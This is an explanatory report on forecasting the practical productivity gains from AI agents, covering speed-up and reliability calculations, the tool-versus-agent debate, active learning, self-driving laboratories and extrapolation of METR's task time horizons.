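# Forecasting the practical gains from AI systems that plan and act

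## What is being forecast and how capability becomes practical gain

Forecasting the practical gains from AI means estimating how much more useful work people will get done because of AI, and by when. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters make such estimates, which vary widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite one projection in which AI raises US output by a total of 1.5% by 2035, and another in which it adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people have different systems in mind or measure different things.

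This report covers AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and change their plans as they gather information, whereas older automation repeats a fixed procedure.

### Scripts, assistants and agents

Invoice checking shows the difference. Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, a clerk in the accounts department compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The three usually agree, but when they don't, someone has to find out why.

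A fixed script can do the comparing. It reads the order number and the total, looks up the order, approves the payment if the figures match, and puts everything else in a queue for a person. This is routine automation, meaning machinery or software that carries out a procedure fixed in advance, as an industrial robot arm does. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. The script fits that description well, since it takes over the matching and leaves the clerk to handle the mismatches.

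With a chatbot, the clerk can paste in a mismatched invoice and get a draft email to the supplier. The clerk still decides whether to ask the supplier or the warehouse, reads the reply, and works out what to do next. Used this way, the chatbot is an assistant, an AI system that answers or drafts on request while a person chooses and carries out the steps.

An agent, or planning-capable system, is an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal, observes the results and revises its plan. For example, an agent might be told to clear a whole queue of invoices, including one from a supplier that billed for 100 chairs when the warehouse recorded 80. The agent searches the department's email, finds a promise that the other 20 would follow, asks the warehouse about them, learns that they arrived broken, and requests a credit note instead of approving the full sum. Nobody specified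 these steps beforehand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more precise version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system engages in "agentic planning" if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. These models connect possible actions with their outcomes, and the system selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. The system can run on any algorithm, as long as describing it this way predicts what it will do. Carlsmith contrasts planning a trip to San Francisco with pulling a hand off a hot stove, which is a reflex. The invoice script is closer to the reflex. Carlsmith grants that the line blurs, since all complex thinking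 consists of many simple steps.

There are many other definitions, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call nebulous in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They instead use working tests for their catalogue of 30 products. Among other requirements, a system must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions. In practice the boundary also depends on the user, who can use the same model as an assistant at one time and as an agent at another. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence because economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Estimates from that work may not apply to agents.

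### Measures of gain

The simplest measure is the speed-up, which is the time a job takes without the AI system divided by the time it takes with it. If a batch of mismatches takes ten hours without the system and four hours with it, the speed-up is 2.5.

The automation rate, a stricter measure, is the share of jobs that a system completes unaided to a standard a client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) applied it to 240 freelance projects, and the agents available at the time completed fewer than 3% of them. An agent that finished nine-tenths of every project would have an automation rate of zero but might still save most of the hours of work.

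Neither measure shows how much the extra output is worth. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day producing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI then halves the time needed for code. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But because code takes less time, the engineer now writes eight pieces a day instead of four. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so measured this way the gain is 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, provided the engineer divides the time sensibly. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pieces of code, the gain is 41%.

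Bigger speed-ups widen the gap. If the time to write a piece of code falls from five hours to one, the same three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it faster. Workers seem to notice the difference between speed and value. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, against a rise in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, so the gap between the answers is more informative than either number.

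Economists use two further measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the accounts department handles the same invoices in half the hours, its labour productivity doubles. If the company then spends everything it saved in wages on servers for the agents, TFP barely changes. And if accounts make up 1% of the company's working hours, labour productivity for the whole company rises by about half a percent. So forecasts of enormous speed-ups and of tiny productivity growth can both be right.

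### The chain from capability to gain

An AI system's ability to do a task turns into a practical gain only if the system does the task reliably, people can check the results with little effort, and the task makes up a large share of the work. Organisations must then adopt the system.

Researchers know more about what AI systems can do than about the practical gains they bring. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, such as processing invoices.

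Reliability has improved more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. They scored reliability separately from accuracy, measuring how consistent results were across attempts, how faults and reworded instructions affected them, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its success. Reliability rose only a little over those two years. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke the rules much less often than the old ones. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but Rabanser and colleagues seem right that an agent that handles nine tasks in ten, and gives no warning about the tenth, can make a good assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

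A small calculation shows what reliability is worth. A clerk needs ten hours for a batch of mismatches. With an agent, the clerk spends one hour on briefing it and checking the result. With probability p the result is good; otherwise the clerk does the whole batch by hand. The expected time in hours is

1 + (1 − p) × 10

At a success rate of 50%, the task takes six hours on average instead of ten, a speed-up of about 1.7. At 70% it takes four hours, a speed-up of 2.5. At 10% the agent saves no time, and below that it wastes time. The agent's own running time hardly matters.

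*GDPval* (2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, applies the same calculation to measured times. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced drafts about 90 times faster than the experts, but its draft beat the expert's in only 39% of cases. Including the time to review drafts and redo the work when a draft fell short reduced the speed-up to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, the work would have taken longer than without AI.

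GPT-5 is an old model now, and the formula understates the gain from using it. Many of the losing drafts were usable, and people can often repair a bad one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore gives a range of speedups for the same data, from 1.12 times if every failed draft must be fully redone to 3.56 times if repairs take no time. Better models barely raise the top of that range, because when somebody spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even an instant and flawless model could not make the work more than 3.7 times faster.

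How easily a result can be checked therefore matters as much as the system's skill. A task is checkable if a computer can score its result quickly, as it can with code that comes with tests. For example, a computer can check whether a payment equals the agreed price, but deciding whether the supplier's story about the chairs is plausible takes judgment.

A firm could skip the check, and Lijo models when that makes sense. In the model, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to fix if it slips through. Checking then saves time whenever the AI system errs in more than about 0.85% of drafts. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower would take 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. Firms that skip both the check and the audit will look fast at first. But a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors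 per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix later.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When an AI agent performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the final output instead of each step, so a longer chain needs no extra checks. But a longer chain is also less likely to come out entirely right. For example, five steps that each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all succeed only 77% of the time. In this model, gains depend on whether the steps that AI does well are next to each other. Gains can also come in jumps, because small improvements may change little until a longer chain becomes worth using, and this makes them harder to forecast by extending a smooth trend.

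Next comes the task's share of the work. Suppose mismatches take up 40% of the department's hours and an agent makes that part five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47

If mismatches took no time, the overall speedup would be 1.67. The remaining work is a bottleneck, a step that has not become faster and so limits the gain for the whole process. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and first used it for computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of processors and human judgment about unfamiliar problems as the part that more agents cannot speed up.

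The table combines the two calculations.

| Agent's success rate | Expected hours for a ten-hour batch | Speed-up on mismatches | Speed-up for the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 70% | 4 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 2 | 5.0 | 1.47 |
| 100% | 1 | 10.0 | 1.56 |

Going from 90% to perfection doubles the speed-up on mismatches but adds very little to the department's overall speed-up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that such "weak links" exist across the whole economy. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but productivity hasn't grown in proportion, because a person still has to decide which calculation to run. The 60% isn't fixed, though. If agents learn to do the rest of the department's work, the ceiling rises, and much of the debate about AI's long-run effects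 is about whether there will always be some part of the work that AI can't do.

Adoption is the last step and may take the longest. If half of all such departments used an agent with a 70% success rate, average hours across the industry would fall by 12%, a speed-up of 1.14 times. Karger and colleagues say that forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread. In their own survey, they separate the two. Their scenarios describe capability, and they count an ability only once an AI system can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do. They also remind respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay use.

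### Reasoning from workings and from past cases

In all the calculations above, the forecaster lists the steps, estimates how well the AI system performs each one, and computes the result. The forecast can be wrong if the list omits a step, such as getting a human signature that an auditor insists on.

The alternative is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. For invoice agents, the class might be earlier accounting software, and the estimate would start from the clerical hours it had saved after five years. Those savings already reflect the effect of auditors. But the forecaster has to choose the class, and the choice can determine the forecast. Agents might belong with accounting software, or with a general-purpose technology such as electricity. People use a general-purpose technology across the economy,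 and it keeps improving and prompts further inventions. If nothing in the past closely resembles agents, past outcomes are a weak guide.

The same person can find both methods persuasive. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but still forecast growth near its historical trend, citing base rates and slow adoption among their reasons. This combination is defensible because past cases are most useful for forecasting adoption, where the obstacles are mostly human and long-standing, and least useful for forecasting capabilities that no earlier machine had.

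### Kinds of evidence

Theory indicates where planning and data gathering should help. Benchmarks measure ability and are easy to repeat, but METR warns that they favour tasks that are easy to score, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real use. Tests built from paid work better reflect what clients want. Controlled experiments compare people working with and without AI, so they capture the time people spend checking its work, but they are expensive. Data on AI in use cover far more work but are skewed because people choose which tasks to give to AI.

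To predict future gains, forecasters use expert elicitation, a structured survey that asks qualified people for numerical forecasts or probabilities. These surveys often include conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. Forecasters also use earlier technologies as reference classes for the pace of adoption, and economic models to estimate national growth from savings on individual tasks.

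## Theory: what planning and data gathering add

Unlike an assistant, an agent can act without waiting for a person and decide what to find out next. People argued about what those abilities are worth long before anyone had built a useful agent, mostly because they worried about safety.

### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that people could get most of the benefit of advanced AI without letting it act. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one to the driver, who decides whether to take it. In his description, a tool and an agent both use existing data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool presents the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.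 Programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool, which would be far safer and still "extraordinarily useful".

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents, partly because a person who has to approve every action becomes a bottleneck, for example in high-speed trading. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

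Gwern's other argument is that a tool is limited to the "existing set of data", while an agent can collect better data. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to grip a cup. A record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so there would be little to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails, and try a better one. Records of expert work have a milder version of this problem because experts avoid the worst mistakes, leaving few examples of how to recover from them.

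Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time afterwards for the exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The proof is fine, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. It doesn't show how big the advantage is, and a real agent can easily be worse than a real tool.

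In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) instead pictured AI as many bounded services, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single agent being in charge. Agents would be one class of product among others. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor this research from outside its fast inner loop, which would remove much of the delay that worries Gwern. He also thought competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

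For forecasting practical gains, bounded services and agents are more similar than they seem. A service that clears a queue of mismatched invoices is bounded, but it still chooses its steps and revises its plan. Drexler's doubts are mainly about agents with broad goals, and a business can save many clerical hours without one. On the separate question of how much a system improves by picking its own data, Gwern cites gains of 50% or more from experiments that adapt as results come in, and far larger gains from active learning on a toy problem.

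### Choosing what to measure

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to learn from. A simple example shows where the large gains come from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature above which a glue fails, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 (the coldest possible temperature) to 1 (the hottest). Each test shows only whether the glue held.

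Suppose the engineer tests at random temperatures. The threshold must lie between the hottest test that held and the coolest that failed. After n tests, neighbouring tests are about 1/n apart on average, so a precision of 0.001 takes roughly a thousand tests, or about 1,500 for 95% confidence. An evenly spaced grid still takes about 500.

Now suppose that the engineer chooses each test in light of the last. The first is at 0.5. If the glue holds, the threshold is above 0.5 and the next test is at 0.75; if it fails there, the next is at 0.625. Every test halves the remaining interval, so after ten tests the interval is 1/1,024 wide. For a precision of ε, the number of tests is roughly

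random choice: 1/ε

halving: log₂(1/ε)

At a precision of one in a million, active learning needs twenty tests instead of a million. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives this as the standard example and adds that such gains typically appear only with simple boundaries and favourable noise.

A method that needs fewer tests can take more days. If each test takes a day and the engineer has 500 ovens, the grid takes one day, while halving takes ten. As a compromise, an engineer with nine ovens can cut the interval to a tenth of its width each day and finish in three days with 27 tests.

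Noise does more damage. Suppose that one test in twenty gives the wrong answer. Halving never goes back to a half that it has discarded, so one early error can make every later test useless, and all ten answers are right only 60% of the time. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that binary search works badly with even a little noise. The engineer can run three tests at each temperature and take the majority result, which raises the chance of success to 93% and still takes only 30 tests. But a real glue might hold on only half the tries near the threshold temperature, where halving concentrates its tests.

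Zhu cites a classical result that active learning offers no improvement under heavy noise. In a newer result, Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing the data always reduces the main term in the number of labels, to a fraction proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. The saving is therefore large if some rule is nearly always right and modest if even the best rule often errs, but it falls far short of the drop from a thousand tests to ten.

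Complicated boundaries shrink the advantage too. If the glue works only in a band 0.001 wide, nearly every test fails, and a failure doesn't show which side the band is on. The engineer needs hundreds of tries to hit it, however cleverly they are chosen. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for many problems, active learning needs as many labels in the worst case as learning from random examples does.

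With more inputs, error falls more slowly as samples are added, and choosing the samples helps proportionally less. For functions with flat regions and sharp edges, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a result that the error after n samples shrinks as n^(−1/d) with random sampling and n^(−1/(d−1)) with active sampling, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, choosing 1,000 samples actively instead of randomly cuts the error from 0.03 to 0.001 with two inputs, but only from 0.50 to 0.46 with ten.

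Chosen queries may also cost more than ordinary business records, which accumulate without anyone requesting them. If a chosen query costs a hundred times as much as a random record, ten queries cost the same as a thousand records.

In ordinary machine learning, the measured gains from choosing which data to gather are often small. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that when labels were scarce, active learning, in which the system chooses which examples to have labelled, improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling. Making altered copies of the labelled examples and learning from unlabelled ones improved results by up to 60%, and adding active learning to these methods still brought some further improvement. The choice of examples no longer matters once the budget covers all of them. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop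 Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a person corrected a defect detector's errors on 15 categories of images, and letting the system choose which images to show made no significant difference to the final accuracy. For metal nuts, however, it reached the same end point in 4 rounds instead of 9.

### Looking ahead before acting

Choosing which data to gather helps a system learn about the world, and planning uses what it has learned. A planning system tries out sequences of actions in its model of the world, scores the outcomes, and takes the first step of the best sequence. It then observes what happened before planning again.

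Games allow a clean measurement of what planning adds, because researchers can switch off the search and leave everything else unchanged. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports this comparison for KataGo, a program that plays Go. Without search, its neural network had an Elo rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulated continuations per move, the same network reached about 3,063, enough for the world's top 500. With 512, it reached about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. A 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one, so the gain from search was very large, though the 4,500 figure is extrapolated from games between versions of the program.

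Each doubling of the search between 8 and 512 continuations added about 240 points, so each further gain of that size took twice as much computing as the one before. Search also relies on the network's evaluation of the positions it reaches. Specially trained opponents could still beat programs of this strength by reaching positions that the network evaluated wrongly.

A program that evaluates positions more accurately can search fewer of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with no knowledge of chess except the rules. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but used its neural network to focus on the promising ones.

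These results are poor guides to office work. The rules of a game give the exact consequence of every move, so a program can simulate millions of moves without harm, and nobody disputes who won. An accounts agent can only guess how a supplier will reply to a disputed bill, and wrong guesses accumulate over a long plan. Planning again after every step corrects some of these mistakes if they show up early and are easy to undo. Software is closer to a game than most work is, since an agent can run its code in a test copy before anyone depends on it.

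### Robots that choose their experiments

The most direct comparison between planning and routine automation comes from laboratories. Robots can work through a fixed list of experiments, such as a grid of recipes. In a self-driving laboratory, the same kind of robot runs the experiments, but an algorithm chooses each one based on the previous results.

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the result of every untested recipe and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule is to choose the recipe with the largest expected improvement over the best one yet. This favours recipes with good predicted results and those with very uncertain predictions. The robot makes and measures the chosen recipe, and the program refits the model.

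Researchers measure the benefit with the acceleration factor, which compares how many experiments two strategies need for the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs / experiments the planner needs

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

| Goal | Reference strategy | Where the data came from | Acceleration factor |
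|---|---|---|---|
| Best synthesis temperature | Human experts | Simulation | 1.3 |
| Film that withstands heat and light | Fixed grid | Physical experiments | 2.5 |
| Conductive battery electrolyte | Random choice | Recorded data | 6 |
| Tough printed structure | Fixed grid | Physical experiments | 18 or 56 |
| Film that withstands light | Fixed grid | Recorded data | 33 |
| Conductive film made at low temperature | Random choice | Recorded data | 100 |

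The tough structure is the best test of planning against a fixed procedure. The grid experiment tested 600 designs three times each. The planner beat the best grid design with 18 times fewer experiments; the figure of 56 uses the planner's own best result within a time budget as the target. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, which reports the original experiment, also describes a further check in which the researchers ran six planned campaigns and made ten copies of each winning design. Five of the six winners beat the design that ranked best in the grid data.

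The factor of 100 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a simulation without noise. In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, fewer than 100 planned samples outdid 10,000 random ones in that simulation. When the researchers added realistic noise, planning still did better, but by less. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven come from physical experiments, and only about 40% of the articles they examined on self-driving laboratories reported any benchmark. Laboratories with disappointing results may well have left those results out, so a typical factor is probably below 6.

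A high speedup factor can also come with only a small improvement in the product. In *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes*, the planner reached 98.5% of the best possible conductivity about six times as fast as random choice (4.5 to 11.5 times across runs). But after the same number of experiments, its best electrolyte was never more than 5% better than the best found by random choice. Conductivity changed smoothly from recipe to recipe and many recipes were good, so random choice soon found a decent one. The order of experiments hardly matters once enough of the possibilities have been sampled. Adesiji and colleagues find that a planner's lead in quality usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per input and then declines.

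Acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of inputs. This seems to contradict the theory on the previous pages, in which extra inputs nearly eliminated the benefit. The results probably differ because the laboratories want one good recipe and can ignore most of the input space, whereas the theory concerns mapping all of it.

People are harder to beat than a grid, at least at the start. In one comparison from the same review, 50 expert chemists tried to find the best conditions for a reaction, using recorded results. Their yields were 15% higher than the planner's over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment the planner was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

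Newer systems may start well, as the chemists did, and keep going, as the planner did. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed grocery-store food colouring with water to match the way a target absorbed light. Bayesian optimisation matched two targets after 21 and 34 mixtures and failed to match the third in 48. An agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5 matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Its prompt labelled the inputs x and the outputs y, without mentioning colour. The agent tried an equal mix and then the four pure liquids, wrote code to fit curves to the results, and changed the type of curve as it went along.

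The experiment is very small, with one run per method and target, and both the agent and the optimiser are planners. A good part of the agent's lead comes from the start, when the optimiser tried random mixtures in its first 12 attempts. By then the agent had already matched two of the three targets.

Planning doesn't help a laboratory whose model is wrong. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) used published data to test planners for laboratories that handle tiny volumes of liquid. On chemistry data, where the model had learned something useful, a planner hit the target after an average of 2.53 measurements, compared with 5.68 by chance. On another group of data sets, two planners needed 3.16 and 3.52 measurements, compared with 3.18 by chance, because the model's assumptions had led to poor first proposals.

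Even a reliable acceleration factor applies only to the number of experiments, so the rest of the work limits the overall speedup. If experiments take up 30% of the time in a materials project, a factor of 6 makes the whole project only 1.33 times as fast.

### When a fixed procedure wins

Exploring is useful only while there is something left to find out. Once a laboratory has found the best recipe, a factory repeats it, and trying variations on the production line would mostly spoil good material. The same is true of any work with stable inputs.

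High volume strengthens the case for a script, because a planning agent costs more per item. A company might receive a million invoices a month, of which 95% match their orders, and use an agent that costs 20 cents per invoice. Running the agent on everything would cost $200,000 a month. If a nearly free script handled the matches and passed the rest to the agent, the bill would fall to about $10,000.

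Planners add less where mistakes do serious damage, because they work partly by trying untested actions. If one untested setting in 200 ruins a $20,000 instrument, each experiment that tries one has an expected loss of $100, on top of the cost of materials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that when language models control laboratory equipment, a wrong command can break a machine, waste scarce materials or injure someone, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. A fixed procedure can also fail, but engineers can test it beforehand on the cases it will be used for.

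Slow feedback removes much of the remaining benefit. According to *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, the speed of the chemical reactions largely determines how fast these laboratories produce data. A planner can't speed up a reaction. If the glue in the earlier example had to age for a year before each result, halving would take ten years, and anyone with 500 samples and enough shelf space would do better to start them all at once. Without feedback, an agent can't correct its model, so an accounts agent that never learns which of its credit notes were mistakes will keep making the same mistakes.

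These conditions often hold for only part of a job, as with the invoices. They can also change once an agent has done its work. An agent that finds out why a supplier's invoices keep failing to match can write a rule for them, and from then on the script handles that supplier. Some of the gain from agents will therefore appear as routine automation, and a forecaster who counts only the hours that agents work will miss it.

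## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can finish

Many forecasts of when agents will take on longer jobs start from a METR graph that plots each leading model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, against its release date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

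### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software and all scored by computer, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, working out how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes 8 hours.

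A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

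p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 completes half of two-hour tasks, 12% of 20-hour tasks and 88% of 12-minute tasks. It completes 80% of 24-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

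The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom separately, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall even when the agent gets better at very long tasks.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If horizons grow at a constant percentage rate, the points lie along the line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

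### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR first published the graph in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over two years, a doubling time in that range would multiply the horizon by 8 to 21.

Growth seems to have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent horizons on the new suite were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

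By November, METR needed longer tasks again. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

These figures come from checkable tasks. Models did worse when METR tried tasks that need judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had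 been clearly below it. METR has too few judgment tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the doubling time stays at d months, the horizon after m months is

27 × 2^(m/d) hours

The table compares the recent pace with the older one.

| Months after November 2026 | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
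| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven 40-hour weeks, and 89 hours is a little over two. Kwa and colleagues, who counted a month of work as 167 hours, expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach one month around September 2027 at the fast pace, which is before that range, and around June 2028 if growth returned to the old, slower pace, which is at the early end of it.

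The doubling time matters more than the starting point for predicting dates. If the starting point of 27 hours is ten times too high, every date moves back by the same amount, 12 months at the fast pace or 23 months at the slow one. The error from a wrong doubling time grows the further ahead one looks. The two columns differ by a factor of three after one year and by more than nine after two.

### What a long horizon means for a job

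An agent with a horizon of 27 hours, measured in human working time, couldn't necessarily do an employee's job for that long, because most people's weeks consist of many small tasks that depend on each other and on things they learned months ago.

The task lengths are also based on how long outsiders take. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours takes a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours, which is the time a company saves by giving the task to an agent.

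Half of the attempts also fail. If an engineer gives an agent a 27-hour task, spends three hours on briefing and checking, and redoes the work by hand when the agent fails, the job takes the engineer 16.5 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.6. If the engineer can split the job into five independent 5.4-hour parts, the agent succeeds at 80% of them, and briefing and checking still take three hours in total, the average falls to 8.4 hours, a speed-up of 3.2. Agents are therefore most useful on tasks much shorter than their headline horizon.

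When a computer can score the result, an engineer can run the agent again after a failure, but this helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give a 75% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated attempts tend to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of agent-task pairs produced all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

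People fail too, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks in the original study. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. By that measure the doubling time was 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is more relevant to a firm choosing between an agent and a contractor. But it is fragile, because it depends on where two gently sloping curves cross, and a small error in either curve moves that point a long way.

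### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Each model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability, and METR has never had many such tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the conclusion also draws on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data sets. That seems a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make any one model's score much more reliable.

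Cost is the main reason for the shortage of tasks. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), said that METR had made about the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are so expensive. Longer tasks cost even more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

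As models get close to solving the whole suite, small choices in the analysis start to affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

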